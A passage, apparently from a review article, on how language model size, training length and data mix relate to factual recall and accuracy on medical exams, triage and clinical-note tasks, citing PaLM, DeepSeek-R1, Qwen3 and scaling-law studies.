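Training a 10-billion-parameter model long enough for each fact to appear 100 times takes the same compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model long enough for each fact to appear 1,000 times. By these figures, the larger model stores roughly 10 billion bits and the smaller one 2 billion when the training data contains no junk, but with junk the larger model stores only about 0.5 billion and the smaller one 0.8 billion.

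The calculation assumes that the effect of junk is the same at both sizes, but it shows how the best split could depend on the kind of fact. A larger model is better for common facts, such as those in general trivia tests. More training may be better for facts that are both rare and buried in unrelated text, at least until they have appeared often enough in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li also cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one by putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies an article's source.

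In a newer study, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether storage grows in proportion to model size at all. For sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, they searched for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise each set perfectly. The model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity rose exponentially with width. They argue that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little to see this.

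The result is hard to apply to medical facts. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, but an uncommon side effect is likely to appear far less often in ordinary training text. Their headline parameter counts also leave out the embedding table, which grew with the number of facts. The same omission distorted Kaplan's estimate of the best model size.

### Rare facts

Outside such experiments, researchers have to estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the invented lisinopril question, these would be documents that mention both lisinopril and bradykinin. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with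 about 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

People who could read a relevant passage did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The group also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that the documents were responsible for the correct answers.

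Accuracy on rare facts improves slowly as models grow. Among BLOOM models, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate is better read as an illustration of how slowly accuracy rose than as a forecast.

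Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and rarity into one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the fitted score is

quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Dividing the two coefficients shows how size can make up for rarity: on a topic with a tenth as many works, a model needs about twice as many parameters to score as well.

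By this formula, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, which has 32 works. Kandpal's estimate is 20,000 times higher. The gap may be partly because Smith and colleagues let each model choose which papers to list, so it could pick the most famous, whereas an exam question requires a particular fact. The formula also explains only 60% of the variation in scores, and the scores of models with equal size but different training differed by up to 0.23.

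Neither study tested medical facts specifically, but a later review is consistent with their findings. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare and specialised knowledge even as average performance has improved. Giving a model the relevant fact with the question avoids much of the problem. When Kandpal's group gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most on the rarest facts.

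### Why developers train past the optimum

Hoffmann's split leaves out the compute needed to run a model after training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Developers of small models therefore train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The examples in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) work out to about 290 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 860 for Google's Gemma 7B.

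Hoffmann's formula, with the constants that Besiroglu's group refitted, implies that a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training the smaller model would take about 30% more compute, but running it would take less. The savings would offset the extra training compute after the model had processed roughly 2.5 trillion tokens in use.

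The two models would have the same predicted loss but might not store the same facts. The smaller one has half the capacity, but each fact would appear 2.6 times as often in its training text if the extra text were of the same kind. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that it would store fewer of the common facts, which appear often enough for either model to learn, and might store more of the rare ones. Training it even longer would help less and less as its capacity filled up.

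Roberts and colleagues make a stronger case for small models by letting them answer more than once. They fixed the compute per question, which gave smaller models more attempts, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. On simple knowledge questions, a heavily trained model with 84 million parameters solved 14.6%, while the best model trained at about Hoffmann's ratio, with 901 million parameters, solved 5.8%.

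But the small model had about 12 attempts per question and the large one had one, so the result doesn't show that the small model knew more. This scoring would make no sense for a medical exam, because 12 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 97% of the time. A model in clinical use would also need a way to tell which of its 12 answers was correct.

Developers can avoid part of the trade-off with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model stored 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary one, even though it used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), the total number of parameters predicted the factual recall of mixture-of-experts models better than the number used per token did.

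Li's study also offers indirect evidence on how much recent training methods have helped small models remember facts. It tested models on up to 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure facts such as the year a museum opened. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size alone explained 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did not score detectably better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, scores at a fixed size rose by about 0.6 points a month on MMLU and about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

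Li concludes that better training improves reasoning and language skills but does not let a model store more facts. The study did not isolate the effect of longer training, and leaked test questions could account for some of the gains on MMLU and GPQA. If the conclusion holds for medicine, a small model trained for a long time should do relatively well on MedQA's patient cases, where it can reason from the details, and worse on MedMCQA's short questions about uncommon facts.

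## Does clinical accuracy rise with model size?

Larger models usually score higher on medical tests. The gain depends heavily on the test, and several studies report a size beyond which accuracy stops rising. These results are hard to interpret because most studies compare models from different developers, which differ in training as well as size. One early study comes closer to isolating the effect of size.

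### PaLM at three sizes

Singhal and colleagues tested PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, along with its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, at the same sizes. All three PaLM models were trained on a single pass through the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute grew in proportion to model size. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

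| Accuracy (%) | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Flan-PaLM 8B | Flan-PaLM 62B | Flan-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 25.7 | 40.9 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA | 26.7 | 43.4 | 54.5 | 34.5 | 46.2 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | 34.0 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 77.2 | 79.0 |

Accuracy on MedQA and MedMCQA roughly doubled from the smallest PaLM model to the largest. This ratio understates the gain because raw accuracy includes correct guesses. After correction for guessing, PaLM's MedQA scores are 0.01, 0.21 and 0.45, in order of increasing model size.

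In results from Singhal and colleagues, PaLM's accuracy on MedQA rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. It gains 15 points from the first increase in size and 18 from the second, and each increase makes the model eight or nine times larger. The results don't show a sudden jump, although Singhal and colleagues suggested that answering medical questions well may be an emergent ability.

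Instruction training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MedQA score by 9.7 points, from near chance to 35.4%, so the model was more capable than its original score suggested. At 540 billion parameters, the same training added only 1.4 points. Increasing the size from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters therefore added 33 points for PaLM but 25 for Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version. Part of PaLM's improvement with size probably came from handling the question format better, which a small model can learn without more parameters.

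With the printed constants and 780 billion tokens, Hoffmann's formula predicts losses of 2.06, 1.97 and 1.92 for the three sizes. The second increase in size lowers the loss by about half as much as the first. PaLM's gain on MedMCQA also shrinks, from 16.7 points to 11.1, but its gain on MedQA doesn't. The predicted losses are approximate because the formula comes from models with different text and a different vocabulary. Even so, the two exams would need separate conversions from loss to accuracy, although both consist of four-option medical questions.

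The scores also allow a small check of the direct law that Krajewski's group proposed, in which the negative logarithm of chance-corrected accuracy falls as a power of compute. Two scores determine the law's two constants, and a third can test its forecast. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored too close to chance to be useful, but Flan-PaLM at the same size did not. On MedQA, Flan-PaLM's chance-corrected scores at 8 and 62 billion parameters are 0.14 and 0.28, with negative logarithms of 1.98 and 1.27. Making the model 7.75 times larger therefore multiplied the negative logarithm by 0.64. The next increase in size is by a slightly larger factor, so the law predicts that the negative logarithm will be multiplied by 0.63, giving 0.79, or an accuracy of 58.9%.

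| Test | Forecast for Flan-PaLM 540B (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | 84.9 | 79.0 |

Sampling error in the two smaller models' scores gives these forecasts margins of roughly 4 to 7 points, so any of the misses could be due to chance. The largest miss is on PubMedQA, which may also have a ceiling. A single human annotator scored 78.0% on it, and Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the test may leave little room for higher scores. BioGPT, a biomedical model with only 355 million parameters, had already scored 78.2%. Flan-PaLM's gain of 1.8 points between 62 and 540 billion parameters may therefore reflect the limits of the test rather than of the model.

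PaLM without instruction training scored 55.0% on PubMedQA at the largest size, down from 57.8%, a difference well within sampling error for 500 questions. A model that answered "yes" every time would also score about 55%, so the largest PaLM's score is no evidence that it was using the abstracts.

Higher exam scores did not make the largest model's advice safe. Clinicians rated answers to 140 health questions of the kind the public asks. They judged that 29.7% of answers from the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM could lead to harm, compared with 5.7% of answers written by clinicians. Of Flan-PaLM's answers, 61.9% agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of the clinicians'. Singhal and colleagues concluded that "scale alone was insufficient".

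The researchers then used 40 example answers from clinicians to learn a short sequence of numbers that is placed in front of every prompt, leaving Flan-PaLM's parameters unchanged. The share of potentially harmful answers fell to 5.9%, although the share with incorrect or inappropriate content rose slightly, from 16.1% to 18.7%. Each answer had only one rater, and the clinicians did not rate the smaller models, so the study can't show whether safety improves with size. It does show that a little further training can change safety greatly at a fixed size.

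### Where size helps most

Warner and colleagues compared far more models, but did not hold the training text fixed. They sorted 61 models into size classes and gave each model a win rate, which reflects how often it outscored the others. The average win rate was 0.37 for models under 7 billion parameters, 0.46 for 7 to 19 billion, 0.50 for 20 to 40 billion and 0.55 for larger models that fit on a single server. Models available only through a developer's online service averaged 0.65, but their sizes are mostly secret.

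The advantage of size varied widely between tests:

| Test | What the model must do | Under 7 billion | Over 40 billion | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedConceptsQA, easy questions | Recall what medical codes mean | 41% | 95% | 53 |
| LongHealth, two tasks | Find information in long patient records | 57% to 70% | 87% | 17 to 30 |
| MedXpertQA | Reason about specialist cases | about 15% | about 29% | 14 |

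An S-shaped accuracy curve would produce this pattern. The accuracy gap between a smaller and a larger model would be widest on a test where the smaller one is near the bottom of the curve and the larger one near the top, and it would be small on a test that is too hard for both.

The small gap between larger and smaller models on MedXpertQA doesn't support Warner and colleagues' conclusion that size brings diminishing returns on very difficult questions. Accuracy also rises slowly at the start of an S-shaped curve, where scores are still close to chance. After chance correction, the larger models score about 0.21, more than three times the smaller models' 0.06. Zuo's group also narrowed the gap by removing questions that weaker models answered reliably, because a moderately larger model would have pulled ahead on those first.

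The type of task matters as well as its difficulty. MedConceptsQA requires a model to recall facts, and even its easy questions concern codes that ordinary text rarely explains. LongHealth supplies the facts in the patient's record, so a model doesn't need the capacity to memorise them. Similarly, increasing Flan-PaLM from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 25 points on MedQA but only 11 on PubMedQA, where the model reads an abstract, though the ceiling on PubMedQA may account for some of the difference.

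A small model can therefore come closer to a large one when it is given the relevant document. But a gap of 17 to 30 points on LongHealth is still large, and larger models are evidently also better at finding a detail in a long record. A hospital that wants a small model for reading records would need to test it on records as long as its own.

Larger models score higher partly because the order and number of answer options affect them less, which has little to do with medicine. When Warner's group shuffled the options, small models' scores usually changed more than large models' did. Small models also lost more accuracy on Medbullets, a set of licensing-style questions, when the test included a fifth option.

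### Total and active parameters

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters, which are all those it stores, or its active parameters, which are those it uses for one token. In an ordinary, "dense" model the two numbers are equal. The compute needed to train and run a model depends mainly on the active count, so N in the rule C = 6ND should be the number of active parameters. The memory needed to hold the model depends on the total.

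Many models' names include both their total and active parameter counts. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The table shows the win rates of some of the models Warner's group tested. The Qwen3 models all write out their reasoning, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models ran at their medium reasoning setting.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Win rate |
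|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 4 | 0.489 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 14 | 0.537 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 0.603 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 20 | 4 | 0.520 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 120 | 5 | 0.577 |

Within each series, the win rate rises with the total number of parameters. It doesn't follow the number of active parameters, since Qwen3 30B-A3B beats the dense 14-billion-parameter model while using less than a quarter as many parameters per token. The larger gpt-oss model also does clearly better than the smaller one, with six times as many total parameters but hardly more active ones. This fits Li's finding that total parameters predict factual recall better than active ones do.

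Some studies count total parameters, some count active parameters, and some mix the two. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* (Buonocore, Russo and colleagues, 2026) grouped models by active parameters. It placed Mixtral 8x7B, which stores about 47 billion parameters, in the 5 to 10 billion class, where it had the best score on one of the three exams. Grouping by total parameters would have made models in that class look weaker.

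### A plateau on Italian exams

Buonocore and colleagues tested 37 models on five-option questions from Italian exams for medical school admission, medical licensing and entry to specialist training. The questions were unpublished, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The table gives the average accuracy for each size class.

| Active parameters | Admission (%) | Licence (%) | Specialist training (%) | Overall (%) |
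|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 billion | 11.5 | 19.9 | 7.1 | 12.8 |
| 1 to 5 billion | 29.5 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| 5 to 10 billion | 46.5 | 46.4 | 49.1 | 47.3 |
| 10 to 50 billion | 75.6 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 78.2 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 81.1 | 86.8 | 92.3 | 86.8 |
| Over 100 billion | 86.1 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 85.9 |

The smallest models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, because they often failed to name one of the options. Average accuracy levelled off above 50 billion parameters. Buonocore and colleagues conclude that there is little or no need to go beyond 100 billion active parameters for questions of this kind.

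The study's results for individual exams weaken that conclusion. The largest models beat the class below by 5 points on the admission exam and by almost 3 on the licensing exam. The overall plateau comes entirely from the specialist-training exam, where the largest models averaged 10 points less than the class below. Yet two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, scored 96.1% and 94.4% on that exam. At least one other model in the class must have scored far lower to bring the average down to 82.3%. One or two poor results, perhaps caused by the format of the answers, could explain the whole plateau.

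The size classes are also uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the sizes of most of their models in the study, so the group estimated them from prices, technical reports and interviews. The group lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as having more than 100 billion parameters, but reports it as the best model in the 50 to 100 billion class. Moving it to the larger class would lower the average accuracy of the 50 to 100 billion class and raise that of the larger one.

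Within a single model family, there was no sign that accuracy stopped rising with size. Llama 3.1 answered 604 of the 966 specialist-training questions correctly (62.5%) at 8 billion parameters and 912 (94.4%) at 405 billion. The best models are now so close to 100% that further growth could add only a few points. The group doubts that this ceiling explains the plateau, because the 405-billion-parameter model missed some questions that the smaller ones had answered correctly. But individual answers can change from wrong to right or from right to wrong even when scores are near the maximum, and each model took the exams only once.

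Errors in the answer key probably matter little here. Llama 3.1 missed 19 questions at every size, and the other leading models also missed four of these. If the official answers to those four are wrong, they lower the highest possible score by only 0.4 points. A key with more errors would matter more on a test where the best models already score 97% or 98%.

### When the smaller DeepSeek model wins

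More surprisingly, *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compared 172 open models on 326,100 medical questions, found that DeepSeek-R1 scored higher with 70 billion parameters than with 671 billion. The averages over 93 datasets were 81.8% and 76.0%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because both models answered the same questions and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.0 to 7.6 points. Bi and colleagues suggest that there may be a best size for this kind of training, beyond which more parameters help little or even hurt performance.

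The two models differ in more than size. DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter model itself, but made the smaller ones by distillation, which here meant further training other developers' models on text generated by the 671-billion model. The 32-billion version started as a Qwen model and the 70-billion version as a Llama model. Calling them one family hides differences in pre-training text, design and further training.

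| DeepSeek-R1 model | Chinese exams (%) | USMLE questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| 14B | 76.3 | 69.5 |
| 32B | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| 70B | 81.5 | 95.5 |
| 671B | 75.5 | 97.0 |

Between 32 and 70 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 18 points on the American questions but by less than 3 on the Chinese ones. Much of that difference may arise because the 32-billion model was built from a Chinese developer's model and the 70-billion one from an American developer's. The 7-billion version averaged 58.3% across all the datasets, while the 8-billion version averaged 69.5%. These two models are nearly the same size, so the 11-point difference must come mostly from how DeepSeek made them.

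The 671-billion-parameter model has a mixture-of-experts design with 37 billion active parameters. It is almost ten times the size of the 70-billion model by total parameters, but about half the size by active parameters. Bi and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, but it can't fully explain the result, because the dense 32-billion model also scored higher.

The scoring may have contributed too. The group stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens and marked it wrong if the model had not yet chosen an option. Models that reason at length can exceed that limit. The group did not count how often this happened to each model, but it reported that the seven DeepSeek-R1 models together gave an answer in the required form 99.2% of the time. Even if every failure came from the largest model, that would affect only about 5.6% of its answers, so cut-off answers could account for the overall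 gap only in an extreme and unlikely case.

The 70-billion model's advantage also varied widely between exams. It led by 13 points on exams for China's most senior grade of physician, scoring higher on all 32 datasets, but trailed by almost 4 points on the entry-level licensing exams. About 99.9% of the questions are in Chinese. Because the average gives each dataset equal weight, the many specialist exams largely determine the ranking, and a different mix of exams could have put the 671-billion model first.

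Scores on the American questions show a clearer ceiling. Phi4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 95.5%, Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.0%, and gpt-oss 120B had the top score at 97.5%. These models range from 14 billion to 405 billion parameters, yet their scores are within about 2.5 points of each other, and the dataset has fewer than 453 questions, too few to rank them reliably. On the Chinese exams, Phi4-Reasoning scored 72.5% and Llama 3.1 405B only 52.0%. The American results alone would suggest that size has stopped mattering. On the Chinese exams, size seems to matter less than language and reasoning training, which can raise scores without adding parameters.

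### Sending patients to the right department

Accuracy can also level off on tasks closer to hospital work. In China, patients usually choose a hospital department themselves or ask a nurse at a guidance desk. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave models 612 conversations between real patients and an automated referral system and asked them to pick the right department from 35. The scores below are averages over four prompting methods, except those for BERT and the human participants.

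| Model or group | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 80.4 |
| BERT (an older, much smaller model) | 76.0 |
| Nurses | 85.1 |
| Doctors | 87.2 |

The best models score around 80%, and the small differences between them mean little. With only 612 conversations in the test, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 3 points in either direction, so the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 could be equally accurate. Liu and colleagues report margins of about half a point for many of the leading models, but these only measure how much the scores varied over five runs on the same conversations.

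On this task, unlike PubMedQA, humans score well above the models' plateau, so the models haven't reached the limit of the test. The doctors' lead may be somewhat inflated, because the group kept only conversations that met its content standards and for which two physicians agreed on the department. This removed many cases on which other doctors would also have disagreed. Still, the doctors worked from the same conversations as the models, so missing information can't fully explain why the models stop near 80%.

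Model size predicts the ranking poorly. Gemma, at 9 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than a Llama model ten times as large, and BERT beat both. The listed sizes are also inconsistent, because DeepSeek-V3's is its total parameter count while Kimi-K2's is only its active count. Kimi-K2 is listed at 32 billion parameters but has about a trillion in total, so the results make it look as though a 32-billion-parameter model matched one many times larger.

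In a second experiment, Liu's group found a larger benefit from letting models question simulated patients and update their choice of department after each reply. Accuracy generally improved during the conversation, most clearly for models whose questions helped distinguish between the likely departments. A small older model does nearly as well as GPT-5 at one-off classification, but that task doesn't involve questioning the patient.

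### From a size trend to a scaling law

A plot of accuracy against size for many developers' models shows how the two were related among the models available at the time. Buonocore's group, for instance, fitted a logarithmic curve to the best licensing-exam scores of multilingual models, and size accounted for 69% of the variation (R² = 0.69). For someone choosing among those models, a larger one was likely to do better. But a developer can't use the curve to predict how much a particular model would improve if it were ten times larger, because the larger models in such a plot often also have better training text, more of it, or more extensive further training, and the curve doesn't separate these effects from the effect of size.

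These other influences can offset a large difference in size. In the comparison by Warner's group, Qwen3 4B Thinking had about the same win rate as Hermes 4 70B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters. Win rates can't support a scaling law in any case, because a model's win rate depends on which models it is compared with.

To fit a scaling law for clinical accuracy, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same mixture of text, with the same further training and the same method of scoring. They would also need to vary the amount of text separately from model size, as Hoffmann's group did for the loss. PaLM meets the first requirement but not the second, since all three models were trained on 780 billion tokens, or 98 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 13 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest.

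The largest PaLM was therefore far from the best use of its compute by Hoffmann's standard of about 20 tokens per parameter. The same compute could have trained a model with 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens, for which Hoffmann's printed formula predicts a loss of 1.89, compared with 1.92 for PaLM. That model might have scored higher on MedQA despite having only about a quarter of PaLM's parameters, especially if the additional text had included more medicine.

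## What changes when the training data are medical?

A developer who wants better medical answers can change the training text instead of the model's size. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many developers continue pre-training a finished general model on medical papers, guidelines or exam material. Scaling laws fitted to this continual pre-training predict the loss on specialist text well, but it is much less certain that clinical accuracy rises as that loss falls.

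### How much specialist text should the mixture contain?

A model that reads only medical text for long enough gets worse at predicting everything else. Developers therefore mix in general text, and have to choose the proportions. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, added the proportion to Hoffmann's formula:

L(N, D, r) = E + A / N^α + B × r^η / D^β + C / (r + ε)^γ

D now counts only the tokens in the continued training. r is the medical share of the mixture when the formula predicts loss on medical text, and the general share, with different constants, when it predicts loss on general text. The last term shrinks as r grows, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when r is zero. r also appears in the data term, because an extra token lowers the loss more when more of the mixture is relevant. For any fixed r, the formula reduces to Hoffmann's.

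Que's group continued training Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters on nine mixtures, for up to 26 billion tokens. The six fields were code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. The R² for the loss on specialist text averaged 0.98. It was lowest for medicine, at 0.958, and the group points out that its medical text was in Chinese while the other fields' text was in English.

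Medicine may not be harder to predict, though. R² compares the errors with how much the loss varies, so it can be low even when the errors are small. The medical fit had the lowest Huber loss, which measures the errors themselves while limiting the influence of outliers, of the six. When the group fitted the law to two model sizes and predicted the third, medicine had the second-highest R², 0.962.

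Researchers can use the law to choose a mixture before training. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens, the group calculated that chemistry text could make up as much as 92.4% of the mixture without raising the general loss by more than 3%. The law predicted a general loss of 2.946 and a chemistry loss of 1.728, and the trained model's losses were 2.945 and 1.729. But the law fails when one kind of text makes up only a few per cent of the mixture, because the loss on that text then rises as training continues.

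Continued pre-training also favours large starting models. With 5 × 10^19 FLOPs of training on legal text, a 14-billion-parameter model that read 0.6 billion tokens reached a loss of 1.31, while a 0.5-billion-parameter model that read 16.6 billion tokens reached 1.49. This figure excludes the compute already used to pre-train the larger model, so the result can help someone choose among free models but is weak evidence about the best use of compute overall.

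Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, put more weight on what the model forgets. During continued training, the general loss typically rises at first and then falls. The group's "critical mixture ratio" is the largest share of specialist text at which the general loss has started to fall again before training ends, and finishes no more than 0.05 above its starting value. For a fixed model size and training length, both losses follow a power law in the specialist share R:

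L(R) = a × R^s + b

The critical ratio itself follows another power law in the number of training tokens T:

R_critical = c × T^u + d

The letters other than R and T are constants, fitted separately for the specialist and general losses. The group pre-trained four models on 200 billion tokens of general text, then continued training for 20 billion tokens with different shares of financial text. Predicted losses at new mixtures were within 0.05% of the measured ones. The predicted critical ratio rose with model size, from 29.8% at 460 million parameters to 47.8% at 3.1 billion. For academic papers, which the group tried only on the smallest model, the predicted ratio was 36.7%. Papers made up about 10% of the original training text and finance less, so the group concludes that a model can absorb more text from a field that its original training already partly covered.

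These shares are far below the 92.4% that Que's law gave for chemistry, but the two laws limit general loss differently. In Que's example, a 3% rise in general loss was 0.086, which is more than Gu's group would accept, and Que's law doesn't require the general loss to be recovering by the end of training. The fields and models also differ. A hospital that needs a model only for medical text could reasonably accept more forgetting than a company that sells a general assistant.

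Gu's group did not test medicine, and each of its fitted curves applies to one model size, so researchers can't yet use small models to predict the critical ratio of a large one. A more serious limitation for clinical questions is that both laws predict loss, not accuracy. Gu and colleagues justify this partly by citing Du's finding that loss tracks test scores, but Du's group found this for a fixed mixture of text, and continual pre-training changes the mixture.

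### A lower loss with a worse score

Translation is a clear case of loss and score diverging. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in various languages. They took copies from different points in its training and trained each further on example translations. They then measured each copy's loss on translations and its BLEU score, which counts how many short word sequences in the model's translation also appear in a human one.

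Two formulas described the results when the pre-training text suited the task:

BLEU = (log(A × D_p^α))^β

loss = E + A / D_p^α

D_p is the amount of pre-training text, and each formula has its own constants. When the pre-training text was half English and half French, adding more of it improved both the loss and the BLEU score for English-to-French translation. When the text was all English, the loss kept falling as the formula predicts, but beyond a certain amount of text the BLEU score fluctuated and sometimes fell, which a developer tracking only the loss would have missed.

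The loss in this experiment was measured on the translation task itself. Bhagia's group recommended using a task-specific loss to forecast accuracy on new tests, but Isik's results show that even this kind of loss can mislead.

The problem occurred when the model was trained on 42 million or 210 million tokens of example translations, but not with the full set of 21 billion, where pre-training hardly mattered. It also did not occur in translation from English to German or Romanian, even after pre-training on English alone. Isik and colleagues attribute the problem to a poor match between the pre-training text and the task, but a model pre-trained only on French still improved steadily at English-to-German translation. A poor match can therefore lead to the failure but does not always do so, and nobody could have predicted from the match alone which language pair would fail.

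Translation is also very different from choosing among four options. For medicine, the experiment is mainly a reason to measure accuracy directly after continual pre-training, especially if the added text differs from the test. Research papers, for example, differ greatly from both exam questions and doctors' notes.

### Do medical models beat the general models they came from?

The direct test is to compare a medical model with the same model before its medical training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Developers had often compared their medical models with unrelated ones, or had used one prompt that happened to suit the medical model. Jeong's group chose the best prompt for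 each model separately and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant.

The table shows how often each side won. Some models had already trained on the exam questions, so the group left those models out of the affected comparisons. "Examples" are solved questions placed in the prompt.

| Questions | Examples | Comparisons | Medical model better | No clear difference | General model better |
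|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0 | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | 3 | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge, choice restricted to the option letters | 0 | 89 | 16.9% | 68.5% | 14.6% |
| Medical knowledge, choice restricted to the option letters | 3 | 89 | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |
| Clinical notes | 0 | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | 3 | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

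On medical knowledge, the general models won three to four times as often as the medical ones when the models could write anything. Much of this lead came from the format of the answers. When the models could answer only with an option letter, the general models won about a seventh of the comparisons, down from more than a third, and the medical models won roughly as often. Medical training had apparently made some models worse at answering in the expected format without removing much medical knowledge.

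The many ties are weaker evidence than they seem because nine of the 13 knowledge tests are single MMLU subjects, which are often too small to show a real gain of a few points. But small test sizes can't explain why the general models won more often than the medical ones.

Some evidence also favours medical training. BioMistral 7B beat its base on four of the 13 knowledge tests without examples and on six with them, and never did significantly worse. Its base was an early Mistral model, though, and BioMistral's scores were still low compared with those of the other models. When the group trained each medical model and its base on a test's own practice questions, the medical models did better on knowledge questions, by an average of 1.6%, but showed no such advantage on clinical notes.

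The largest gains were on clinical notes. Clinical-Camel 70B beat its base on seven of eight sets of questions about notes, and Med42-v1 70B beat its base on six and lost to it on none. Both were built from a version of Llama 2 that had no instruction training, and their added text included conversations and medical material. Some of their advantage may come from having learned to respond to a request. Three solved examples also show a model how to respond, and when these were provided, Clinical-Camel no longer beat its base on any of the three sets that the group could still use. Med42-v1 still beat its base on two of the three, so learning to respond doesn't explain all of the advantage.

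Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models may already have been trained on much of the medical text that developers add later, since most of it comes from public sources such as PubMed. Using a better general model can also raise scores more than medical training does. On a public leaderboard of medical tests, the general Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outscored an earlier medical model with 70 billion.

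The comparison covers general models from 2023 and 2024 and mostly public medical text, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from better data or different training. Jeong's group also did not measure the loss on medical text, so the comparison doesn't show how accuracy relates to the loss that scaling laws predict. Medical training may have lowered that loss without raising accuracy, as in Isik's experiment, or it may have barely lowered the loss because the text was already familiar. Measuring both loss and accuracy for the same models could distinguish these explanations.

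### Models trained on patient records

Researchers have controlled scale more carefully in a different kind of medical model, which is trained on coded patient records instead of ordinary text. Each diagnosis, drug order, test result or gap in time becomes one or more tokens. The model learns to predict the next token in a patient's history, so its loss is defined in the same way as a language model's. To estimate a patient's risk of an outcome, researchers have the model continue the history many times and count how often the outcome occurs. If 5 of 20 continuations include a return to hospital, the estimated risk is 25%.

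Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, trained models on electronic health records (EHR) from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at one Boston hospital. Like Hoffmann's group, they varied model size at each fixed compute budget, and they also found that loss fell and then rose as size increased. The best model size grew as C^0.58 and the best number of tokens as C^0.44, where C is the compute budget.

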